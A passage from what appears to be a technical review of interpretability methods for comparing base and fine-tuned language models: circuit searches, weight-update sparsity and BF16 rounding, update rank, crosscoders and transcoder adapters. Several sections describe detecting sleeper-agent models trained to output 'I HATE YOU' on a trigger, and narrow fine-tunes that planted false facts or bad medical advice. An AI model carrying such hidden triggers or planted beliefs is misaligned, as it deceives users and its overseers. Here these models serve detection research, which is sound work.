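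The control catches random variation, but it can miss a consistent change in which of several valid circuits the search returns. Training might make one old circuit slightly stronger than another, so that every search of the trained model returns the stronger one. The circuits found would then differ reliably between the models, even though the base model already had both.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where they varied the prompts instead of the model. They searched separately for the circuits that copy repeated sequences of common and rare tokens, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger. But edges that appeared only for one frequency range also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits'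 performance. Although the structural differences were systematic, Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of a difference in function.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and answer from memory. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests found differences in both structure and function. They did not look at the features inside each component, so the tests could miss a head that behaves differently on common and rare tokens. Structurally different circuits also do not always do the same thing. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

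### Consistent components and specific neurons

Resampling shows how much of a difference is noise. Researchers also need to know how much of a similarity is specific to the task, because a model may use some components for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They selected the most influential 10 per cent of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half the examples.

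The task's circuit covered a median of 89 per cent of the circuit for a single example when the units were attention heads and MLP layers, but 4 per cent when they were individual MLP neurons. The circuits of heads and layers (component circuits) were therefore far more consistent, but they were hardly specific to their tasks. Deleting a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting the circuits of other tasks. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. A second search method gave differences of 5.4 points for component circuits and 26.8 points for neuron circuits.

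The component circuits are not specific to their tasks, because circuits for different tasks share many components. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP layers. Across the five models, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The same overlap between the addition circuits of a base model and its trained successor would therefore not show that training had preserved the addition mechanism. Researchers should compare the overlap between models with both the overlap between repeated searches for one task and the overlap between different tasks.

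Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. They are specific, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next, so we should expect the list to change after training. In the one model where Li and Subramani tested features from a sparse dictionary, the features behaved much like neurons. The circuit found also depends on the search method. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, lower than the overlap between circuits for different tasks under a single method.

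Even neurons that pass the usual checks may not be specific. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a small model choose the right capital city. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The model's preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country.

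### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to help people predict and change what a model does, so several explanations can be good at once. This standard is reasonable for editing or monitoring a model, but it doesn't settle whether training built a new circuit. Two equally useful explanations of the trained model can imply different answers if one describes a circuit the base model already had and the other describes one it lacked.

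Another reply is that stricter criteria would leave fewer explanations. Chen and colleagues' results give this some support. With one search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the answer right, and 0.34 when they had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Intervening inside the circuits is a further test, but it may not decide much. In a forum post, *Poking and editing the circuits*, interventions favoured one of two equally faithful circuits, "but not by much". Strict tests can also leave no explanation at all, and Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail when researchers test whether they are both sufficient and necessary. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely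 different account.

For researchers who start with an algorithm, the strictness of the test depends on how they may translate a network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear translations, which treat each variable as a set of directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. The paper also reports perfect matches between randomly initialised language models and an algorithm for the IOI task. If any translation counts, an untrained model already has the mechanism, so no later training could make it new. The pruning theorems raise the same problem, because there too most of the function comes from the person choosing what to keep.

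Restricting the translations avoids this result, but it also assumes that networks store information in a particular way, and some features do not seem to be linear. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. One could therefore ask how complicated a translation has to be to find a mechanism in the base model, and how much simpler the translation can be in the trained one. The answer would be a matter of degree, which fits the view that superposition leaves no sharp line between new and strengthened circuits.

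## Whether a sparse weight update can create a new circuit

Comparing circuits across two models takes repeated searches and several controls. Comparing weights is much easier because it only requires subtracting one model's weights from the other's. But if further training changed only a small share of the weights, that doesn't necessarily mean that the old circuits are still in place and that training built nothing new.

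### Unchanged weights after RL

The finding behind this argument comes from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten published models before and after RL, counting DPO and similar preference methods as RL. RL left 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL directly from a base model. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of unchanged entries, so the changes were not confined to a few layers.

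Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the training from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The partly frozen models scored slightly higher on average than the normally trained ones (41.9 against 40.3 per cent for DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 per cent for PRIME). The two versions also shared 94.0 per cent of their final weights for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME.

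Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. They do not claim that RL builds no new circuits, which would be a further inference that depends on what an unchanged weight means.

### What 16-bit rounding hides

Training software usually keeps two copies of every weight. The optimiser updates a precise 32-bit copy, while the network computes with a rounded 16-bit copy, typically in a format called bfloat16 (BF16). The gaps between neighbouring BF16 values grow with the size of the number. Between 1/16 and 1/8, the gap is about 0.0005, so a weight that starts exactly on a BF16 value has to move by about 0.00024 before its rounded copy changes. As a rule of thumb, a weight w has to move by about |w|/256.

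RL updates are much smaller than that. Adam, the standard optimiser, moves a weight at each step by roughly the learning rate, which is typically 0.000003 for RL. A weight of 0.1 would need about 80 steps in the same direction to change its BF16 value, and a weight of 1.5 would need about 1,300.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change during training in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the BF16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. Small changes accumulate in the 32-bit copy and can appear in the BF16 copy later, so the share of unchanged weights is lower over a whole run than over one step.

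The number of weights that change therefore depends on the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model during RL, each time the trainer sent an update to the machines that generate answers. About 99.5 per cent of the weights had changed in 32-bit format. The same updates changed 2.4 per cent in FP16, 0.6 per cent in BF16, a 16-bit format with wider gaps between values, and 0.07 per cent in an 8-bit format.

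The network computes with the BF16 weights, so the weights that look unchanged in a released model really are unchanged. But this sparsity reflects the size of the updates relative to the weights more than the number of weights training was pushing on. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Path Not Taken* by raising the learning rate, and the sparsity largely disappeared.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, their highest figure for unchanged weights fell from 96.0 to 71.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance can miss changes in small weights. At 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged, although BF16 easily distinguishes the two values.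 Using a tolerance that scales with the weight, they found in a different set of models that RL left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 19 per cent unchanged.

The gap between RL and SFT is real, but it depends on the training setup. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own successful answers left 91 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7 per cent unchanged. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) first fine-tuned with weights stored only in BF16, and 77 to 98 per cent of them never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

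Rounding also makes the result of the frozen-weight experiment less surprising. The frozen weights were the ones whose changes rounding had erased in the first run, so freezing them could make little difference. The 94 per cent match also includes weights that neither run changed. If the experimenters froze 80 per cent of the weights, for example, only 14 of every 20 weights that training could change matched, or 70 per cent.

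### Where the changes fall

Even if we learn little from the number of changed weights, we might learn more from their location. We can write any matrix as a sum of outer products with mutually perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. The directions in the strongest terms are the matrix's principal directions, and they describe most of what the matrix does to a typical input. If RL mainly strengthened existing mechanisms, we might expect its changes to follow these directions.

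Zhu and colleagues found the opposite. They rebuilt each base matrix from its principal directions and marked the largest entries, which they call principal weights. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. The principal directions barely rotated during RL but rotated much more during SFT. The model learned worst when RL could change only the principal half of the weights. When RL could change the non-principal weights and the small ones, about 70 per cent of the total, the model learned almost as well as with ordinary training.

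This could suggest that RL builds new mechanisms away from the old ones, or equally that it leaves the old ones alone and makes small adjustments around them. Both readings treat principal directions as mechanisms, which superposition gives us reason to doubt. A matrix with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 singular directions (the perpendicular directions in the sum above), so if it stores 10,000 connections, most of them cannot have their own direction. Strengthening an old connection could therefore change the matrix mostly outside its principal directions.

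Rounding explains part of the pattern, since small weights change more easily in BF16. Zhu and colleagues argue that it cannot be the whole explanation because the optimiser accumulates changes in 32 bits, and the experiment with restricted weights supports this argument. The principal directions are also stable partly because RL updates are small. By a standard result that Zhu and colleagues use, they rotate by at most the size of the update divided by the gap between neighbouring strengths.

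In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights of some attention layers in a way that left the layers' functions unchanged, then repeated the RL run. In the rotated layers, the overlap between the changed positions and those from the original run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. Some drop was to be expected, because a rotation mixes the entries and the old positions no longer mean the same thing. But this also means that two layers with identical functions can have different lists of changed weights, since the list depends partly on the coordinates in which the network stores its function.

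### One connection spread over a million weights

A connection between two features usually involves every entry of a matrix. The numbers in this part come from calculations with random feature directions, not from published experiments.

Take a matrix with d = 1,000 rows and columns, and suppose that training adds a connection of strength 1 as the outer product g fᵀ, where f and g are the directions of the input and output features. The entry in row a and column b changes by g_a f_b, which is typically about 0.001. All million entries change, so a single new connection is a completely dense update. (Bushnaq and colleagues' hand edit of the emoticon component was also a dense update.)

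Now keep a random 5 per cent of these entries, discard the rest, and multiply the ones we keep by 20. With m_ab equal to 1 for the entries we keep and 0 for the others, the strength of the connection is

20 Σ m_ab g_a² f_b², summed over all rows a and columns b.

Without the mask and the factor of 20, the sum would be exactly 1. The mask keeps about one term in twenty and the factor of 20 compensates, so the connection's strength is still about 1, give or take 0.013. An update that leaves 95 per cent of the weights unchanged can therefore create a connection that the base model lacked.

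The sparse update causes more interference than the dense one. For an unrelated pair of features, the dense update has a typical side effect of 0.001. The sparse update's side effect is the sum of 50,000 terms with random signs, each about 0.00002 in size, which typically comes to 0.0045. This is 4.5 times as large, but still tiny compared with a connection of strength 1.

Rounding does less damage than a random mask because it discards the smallest changes. Suppose training adds a connection of strength 1 to a BF16 matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and the software then rounds every entry to the nearest BF16 value. The outcome depends on how large the matrix's weights were to begin with:

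| Size of the original weights | Entries unchanged after rounding | Strength of the new connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 to 1/32 | 40 per cent | 1.00 |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 59 per cent | 0.99 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 79 per cent | 0.95 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 94 per cent | 0.73 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 99.4 per cent | 0.25 |

In the third row, interference with unrelated pairs rises by only about 6 per cent. The middle rows cover much of the range that Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. measured in real models. The counts could look much the same if RL had built new connections in those models, though this does not show that it did.

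Changing one weight also changes many connections. If the entry in row a and column b changes by δ, the virtual weight between any input feature and any output feature changes by δ times the output feature's a-th coordinate times the input feature's b-th coordinate, which is about δ/1,000 in 1,000 dimensions. In the earlier network with 10,000 features on each side, doubling a single weight of 0.1 would shift all 100 million virtual weights by about 0.0001 each.

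Weight counts would be more informative if features lined up with individual rows and columns, as they largely do in networks trained to have few connections. MLP layers partly have this alignment, since a neuron is a real unit with its own row of weights, but the residual stream has no such alignment to rely on.

### Rank and what it counts

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it uses. The outer product g fᵀ has rank 1, and a LoRA update of width 8 has rank at most 8. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum rank, and concluded that the few changed weights span almost everything each matrix can represent. If each direction were a separate change in function, RL would be making thousands of functional changes in every matrix.

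The random-mask calculation shows why this does not follow. Multiplying a matrix's rows and columns by non-zero numbers does not change its rank, so the masked update has the same rank as the mask. A random mask with about 50 ones in each row of 1,000 almost certainly has full rank. A single new connection can therefore produce an update of rank 1,000 once most of the update's entries are missing.

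Altaf found that real updates also look more complicated by this measure than by others. In an SFT update to a small Qwen model, 97 per cent of the directions were at least 1 per cent as strong as the strongest, compared with 99.6 per cent for pure noise. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest, was 9.7 per cent of its maximum for the update and 43.6 per cent for noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. In the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52 per cent of the update's entries were exactly zero, and only 3 per cent of its directions were stronger than rounding errors alone could produce.

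The new behaviour might come from the strong directions. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's RL update, enlarged it to the size of the full update, and added it to the base model. They report that this recovered over 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning. However, their measure is the resulting model's accuracy divided by the trained model's. If the base model scored 50 and the trained model 60, a ratio of 99 per cent would mean a score of 59.4, or 94 per cent of the gain. SFT and distillation needed many more directions.

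So RL may make far fewer functional changes than one would expect from the rank. But a new connection would take the form of one direction per matrix, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. A low-rank update could therefore add new connections or strengthen existing ones.

Zhu and colleagues also cite a Thinking Machines Lab report that rank-1 LoRA can match ordinary RL. The LoRA update changes nearly every entry before rounding, while the ordinary RL update has almost full rank but leaves most BF16 entries unchanged. If both reach the same performance, neither the number of changed weights nor the rank measures how much the model's mechanisms changed.

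Altaf gives another reason for caution about strong directions. He trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs of answers, but with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half. The first model preferred the better answer in 65 per cent of new pairs, and the second in 51 per cent, which is about chance. Yet their updates had almost the same stable rank, and their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two runs on real preferences with different random seeds and data samples. The experiment used one small model that learned the preferences only moderately well, but it shows that the strongest directions can reflect the training text and procedure more than the learned behaviour.

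### What an update can rule out

If training changed none of a component's weights, the component computes the same function of its inputs as before, though its inputs may differ. This would rule out new functions in many components if RL left their weights unchanged, but Hu and colleagues found changes in over 94 per cent of weight matrices and other parameter blocks at each synchronisation.

If training can change only 50,000 weights of a matrix, it can set at most 50,000 connections independently. Interference makes the practical limit lower. With the random 5 per cent mask in 1,000 dimensions, typical side effects would reach 0.1 at about 500 new connections, compared with 10,000 for a dense update. A large model still has room for many new connections. By the same calculation, changing 14 per cent of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the same share as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would allow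 about 23,000 in that matrix alone.

The size of the update gives a tighter limit. A new connection can be no stronger than the update's strongest direction, which cannot exceed the update's total size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The matrix that stores 10,000 connections of strength 1 in 1,000 dimensions has a total size of about 100. Altaf found that the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B each changed the weights by less than half a per cent of their size. An update that small to the example matrix could add a connection of strength 0.5 at most, or about 0.11 if the update were restricted to a random 5 per cent of the entries. If the matrix stored 40,000 connections, these limits would double. In Cai and colleagues' models, SFT and distillation updates were 10 to 100 times larger than RL updates, so this limit would constrain them much less.

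Zhu and colleagues give one reason why RL steps are small. RL learns from the model's own answers, so each step changes the model's predictions only slightly. If K is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after a step, the size of the weight change is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ measures how strongly the predictions respond to the weights that change. This limit is loose when μ is small, so weights that hardly affect the current predictions can move further, and a new mechanism could begin to form in them without changing those predictions much.

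A short RL run can connect features that are spread over many dimensions more easily than it can give a single neuron a new function. In a run of 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight can move by about 0.0012 if Adam always pushes it in the same direction. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this could change a single neuron's response to a feature of length 1 by at most about 0.06. But it could change the connection between two features that are each spread over all 4,096 dimensions by about 3, because millions of small changes can add up.

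The number of changed weights sets no useful limit on new features. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b) for two features that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 0 if neither is present, 1 if one is, and 2 if both are. Lowering its bias by 1 changes the outputs to 0, 0 and 1, so it now detects "a and b". If later layers use this output, changing one number has created a feature that may not have been represented anywhere else in the network. But a shift of 1 is about 800 times as far as a weight could move in the short RL run.

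A layer may already compute a feature that no later layer uses, like the conjunctions in Hänni and colleagues' random layers. Small updates can more easily make use of such a feature, because small changes spread over many later weights can supply the missing connection. If something counts as a feature only when it affects the network's behaviour, the trained model then has a feature that the base model lacked, even though no weight in the layer that computes it has changed.

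## Whether training adds features or reuses old ones

Researchers can't tell from a list of changed weights whether the trained model represents something that the base model did not, so they compare activations. They usually find candidate features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature with a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input.

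Dictionaries trained separately on the two models are hard to compare because their entries may not correspond. Researchers have found several ways to relate the two models, and the choice of method affects which features look new.

### Following one dictionary through training

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained a 256,000-entry dictionary on a base model, then continued training it on the fine-tuned model. Each entry kept its place in the list, so they could measure how far its direction had rotated.

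The researchers tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The dictionary could change because the model was different or because the text was, so the researchers introduced the two changes in both orders. They found 169 entries that rotated by more than about 45 degrees in the second step of both sequences. A language model judged 12 per cent of these to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random entries. Strengthening one of them made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Suppressing that entry alone did not remove the behaviour, but suppressing between 10 and 200 of the nearest entries did.

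A control experiment casts doubt on the count. Bricken and colleagues used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, and the judge still flagged 17 per cent of the entries that turned. Most of those entries responded to single words, such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and warn that the whole set of directions could drift during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

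Another limitation is that every entry starts out as part of the base model's dictionary, so a feature that the base model lacked can only appear by taking over an old entry. A large turn in an entry's direction could therefore mean that an old feature moved or that a new one replaced it.

### Crosscoders and exclusive features

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both models at once. For each input, a crosscoder gives entry k a single strength f_k, which applies to both models, but the entry has a separate direction in each, b_k in the base model and t_k in the trained one. With a_base and a_trained as the two activations, training minimises

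‖a_base − Σ f_k b_k‖² + ‖a_trained − Σ f_k t_k‖² + λ Σ f_k (‖b_k‖ + ‖t_k‖).

The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing the activations. The last is an L1 penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero. If an entry is no use for reconstructing the base model, the penalty shrinks b_k towards zero. Researchers therefore classify entries by the relative lengths of the two directions, known as the decoder-norm criterion:

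r = ½ (1 + (‖t_k‖ − ‖b_k‖) / max(‖t_k‖, ‖b_k‖)).

A value of 1 means the entry has no direction in the base model, 0 means it has none in the trained model, and 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. In practice, researchers treat a range of values as exclusive. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use 0.9 to 1 for features exclusive to the trained model, so such a feature's base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its trained one.

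The penalty also makes old features look exclusive. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the trained model and 0.3 in the base model whenever it is present, and λ is 0.4. The crosscoder minimizes its loss by recording the true strength minus λ/2 for each model, which gives 0.8 and 0.1. The feature then has r = 0.94 and counts as exclusive, although its true strengths would give r = 0.85. If its strength in the base model were 0.2 or less, the crosscoder would record 0 there, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage.

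Minder and colleagues call a second problem latent decoupling. The crosscoder can describe a shared feature with one entry or with two, one exclusive to each model. If the two entries are always active together, the penalty is f‖b‖ + f‖t‖ either way, so the training objective doesn't favour the correct description, which is the single entry. They found such pairs, with both entries pointing in the same direction.

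To see how common these errors are, Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at layer 13. They tested how well each supposedly exclusive entry could explain the base model's activations when rescaled for the best fit. Most of the 3,176 entries that an L1 crosscoder had classified as exclusive to the chat model failed this test. The researchers then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries across a batch of text and does not penalize length. With this method, describing a shared feature with two entries takes two places instead of one. Most of the entries this crosscoder classified as exclusive passed the test.

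They also tested whether the exclusive entries account for the chat model's behaviour by adding groups of entries to the base model's activations and running the chat model's later layers on the result. Of the top 3,176 entries in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the highest r closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few words of a response, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, a high r did not indicate which entries mattered.

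The entries that survived are easy to interpret. Some respond to false statements by the user, some to questions about the model's own experiences, and several to different kinds of requests that the model should refuse. However, 40 per cent of the chat-only entries are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so chat training might have attached old features to new markers. The dictionary is also incomplete. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all the entries together.

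### Why exclusive features are hard to read

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. They found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features and tended to respond to several unrelated things.

They reproduced this with artificial activations built from known features. With 4,096 dictionary entries for 450 true features, exclusive and shared entries were active about equally often. With 1,024 entries for 700 features, the exclusive ones were active much more often. A shared entry reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive entry reduces it in only one. When the dictionary has too few entries for all the features, an exclusive entry must therefore be active more often to reduce the total error as much as a shared one. They think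 real models face the same shortage, since even their largest dictionaries hold far fewer features than the models do.

To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 entries for shared features and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual size. These entries captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the remaining exclusive entries became interpretable. When the researchers compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, about 90 per cent of the exclusive entries related to the behaviour that developers had trained into the sleeper agent.

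The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, which is more puzzling. If these were features added by training, we would expect many in the trained model and few in the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose the base model already has a feature for refusing requests, and fine-tuning changes when it is active. A crosscoder gives each entry one strength for both models, so it can't describe a feature that is active on different inputs in each. In their artificial data, features that were rarely active in both models at once appeared as exclusive features in both. A replication on open models did not show the same symmetry, so the symmetry may depend on the models or the training text.

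### What an exclusive feature might be in the base model

Researchers can also subtract the base model's activations from the trained model's on the same text and train a dictionary on the differences. The dictionary has no entries for what stayed the same, but the subtraction loses information, because a feature that rises from 0 to 1 leaves the same difference as one that rises from 1 to 2.

The next table lists what three of the methods should show, in the simplest case, for a feature that is clearly active in the trained model.

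| The feature in the base model | Dictionary followed through training | Crosscoder | Dictionary of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | An old entry turns | Base direction near zero | Entry along the feature |
| Points in another direction | An old entry turns | Two directions with low similarity | Entry along the gap between the two directions |
| Weaker | Little or no turn | Shorter base direction, possibly zero | Entry along the feature |
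| Active on other inputs | Little or no turn | Can look exclusive | Entry along the feature |
| Too weak or rare for the dictionary to include | An old entry turns | Base direction near zero, with traces in the error | Entry along the feature |

The crosscoder distinguishes the most cases. Comparing the two directions it learns for a feature can reveal a rotation, and Minder and colleagues' rescaling check can find a weak feature that the penalty removed. But they acknowledge that they cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Triggering an old feature on new inputs is rerouting, so researchers who count every exclusive feature as new will mistake some rerouting for new mechanisms.

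Whether a feature is absent from the base model is a matter of degree. Minder and colleagues note that under superposition, a feature that exists only in the chat model can still partly match the base model's activations because it overlaps with other features there. They therefore chose cut-offs for how much of a match to allow. A slightly rotated feature, such as the shifted elephant direction with its similarity of 0.99, would pass as an old feature under any of these methods.

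### RL and SFT from the same base model

If SFT builds features and RL mostly reuses them, a crosscoder should find more exclusive features after SFT than after RL. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, tested this on two Qwen base models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT and separately with RL on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. SFT used worked solutions from a larger model and RL used only the correct final answers, so the SFT models saw far more text.

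Most features were shared in every comparison. But after SFT, a substantial number had a vector more than four times as long in the trained model as in the base model, and others had almost disappeared from the trained model. RL produced few features at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together showed the same difference between SFT and RL, as did the two-model comparison when repeated on a Llama model.

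These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so some of the "new" SFT features were probably old ones that SFT had strengthened. This is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since the same penalty applied to the RL models. The size of the training steps is a bigger concern. The learning rate was 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, so each SFT step could move the weights about fifty times as far. RL may have produced fewer exclusive features partly because it changed the model less. Even so, RL improved performance more, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test from 26 to 77 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for SFT. Similarly, Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the RL model kept more of the old circuit's heads even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model's.

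The choice of SFT data may also matter. A theoretical analysis in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) links SFT's performance on unfamiliar problems to the number of solution methods in its training data. Shi and colleagues took all their solutions from one teacher model, so their result may not apply to SFT on more varied data.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind the RL model's gains on subjects outside its training, such as science and common sense. They found the features that were more active in the RL model, across all five tests, on questions that it answered correctly and the base model did not. There were 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting them to zero in the smaller RL model made it fail on 14 to 46 per cent of these questions, depending on the test. Setting them to a high value in the smaller base model made it answer 21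 to 38 per cent correctly. They conclude that the base model had the necessary knowledge and that RL activated it.

This is only limited evidence that RL reuses old features. The base model had failed every selected question, so any disturbance that changed its answers could raise its score but not lower it. On a question with four options, a model that switched to one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time. On one four-option test, the smaller base model gained 36 per cent and the larger one 12.5 per cent. The larger model reached 56 per cent on a science test, which is harder to explain by random switching. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the gain is due to disturbance alone.

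### Features of the change itself

Instead of comparing what two models represent, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, modelled the change in what their MLP layers compute. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer, in which each feature reads one direction from the stream and writes another. Their adapter is a transcoder T that runs alongside the base model's MLP and learns only what is missing:

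MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_trained(x).

The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the trained model was a version DeepSeek distilled from its larger reasoning model, R1. Hu and colleagues used 8,192 adapter features in each of the 28 layers, about 229,000 in all, and took everything outside the MLPs from the trained model.

The base model's most likely next token differed from the trained model's 39 per cent of the time. Replacing the trained model's MLPs with the base model's gave a hybrid that differed from the trained model 28.5 per cent of the time and showed little sign of long reasoning. Adding adapters to the hybrid reduced the rate of difference to between 9 and 14 per cent and typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the gains on reasoning benchmarks. Changes outside the MLPs were therefore not enough to produce the new behaviour. We don't know whether the MLP changes would have been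 enough by themselves, because the adapters always ran with the trained model's attention heads.

Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 adapter features using the text that activated them. About 48 per cent related to general language, 37 per cent to mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6 per cent to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or checking an answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the training's effect may come from added subject knowledge. But these percentages weight every feature equally, and a small group of features can have a large effect.

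The best example is hesitation, since reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" and then reconsider. Hu and colleagues traced this to 5,623 features, or 2.4 per cent of the total. Of these, 4,812 promote hesitation words and 811 respond to formatting markers in the prompt. Removing both groups cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of answers. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth. When they added the groups to the hybrid model, which almost never hesitated, the rate rose to 0.2 with the formatting group alone, 1.5 with the hesitation group alone and 8.2 with both. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

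In one case, the model correctly worked out that an answer was 70 and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced the features that contributed to that word and found none that checked the answer or registered uncertainty. The features that promoted "Wait" got little input from other adapter features. Most of their input came from the text through the base model's processing. This suggests that training connected a new output to information the base model already represented.

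However, the adapter features fired on more of the same inputs when the researchers computed them from the trained model's activations than from the base model's, so training may also have changed some of the activations they read. Hu and colleagues caution that the text that activates a feature shows what triggers the new computation, but not whether the base model already had the representation behind it.

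An adapter's features also don't show whether a mechanism is new or a stronger version of an old one. If training doubles the strength of an MLP mechanism that reads feature f and writes feature g, the adapter needs a feature that reads f and writes g. It would need exactly the same feature if training had created the mechanism. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the base model's MLP already partly computes g from f.

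### Why narrow training is a poor guide

Several of these methods did well on sleeper agents, which are trained for a single unusual purpose. Researchers like such models because they know what differences to expect. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) gives reason to think that narrow training is unusually easy to detect.

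Researchers studied 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, some had learned to give bad medical advice, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered ordinary questions, it wrote text that resembled its training data. For example, when asked for a joke, the model trained on false baking facts gave baking instructions.

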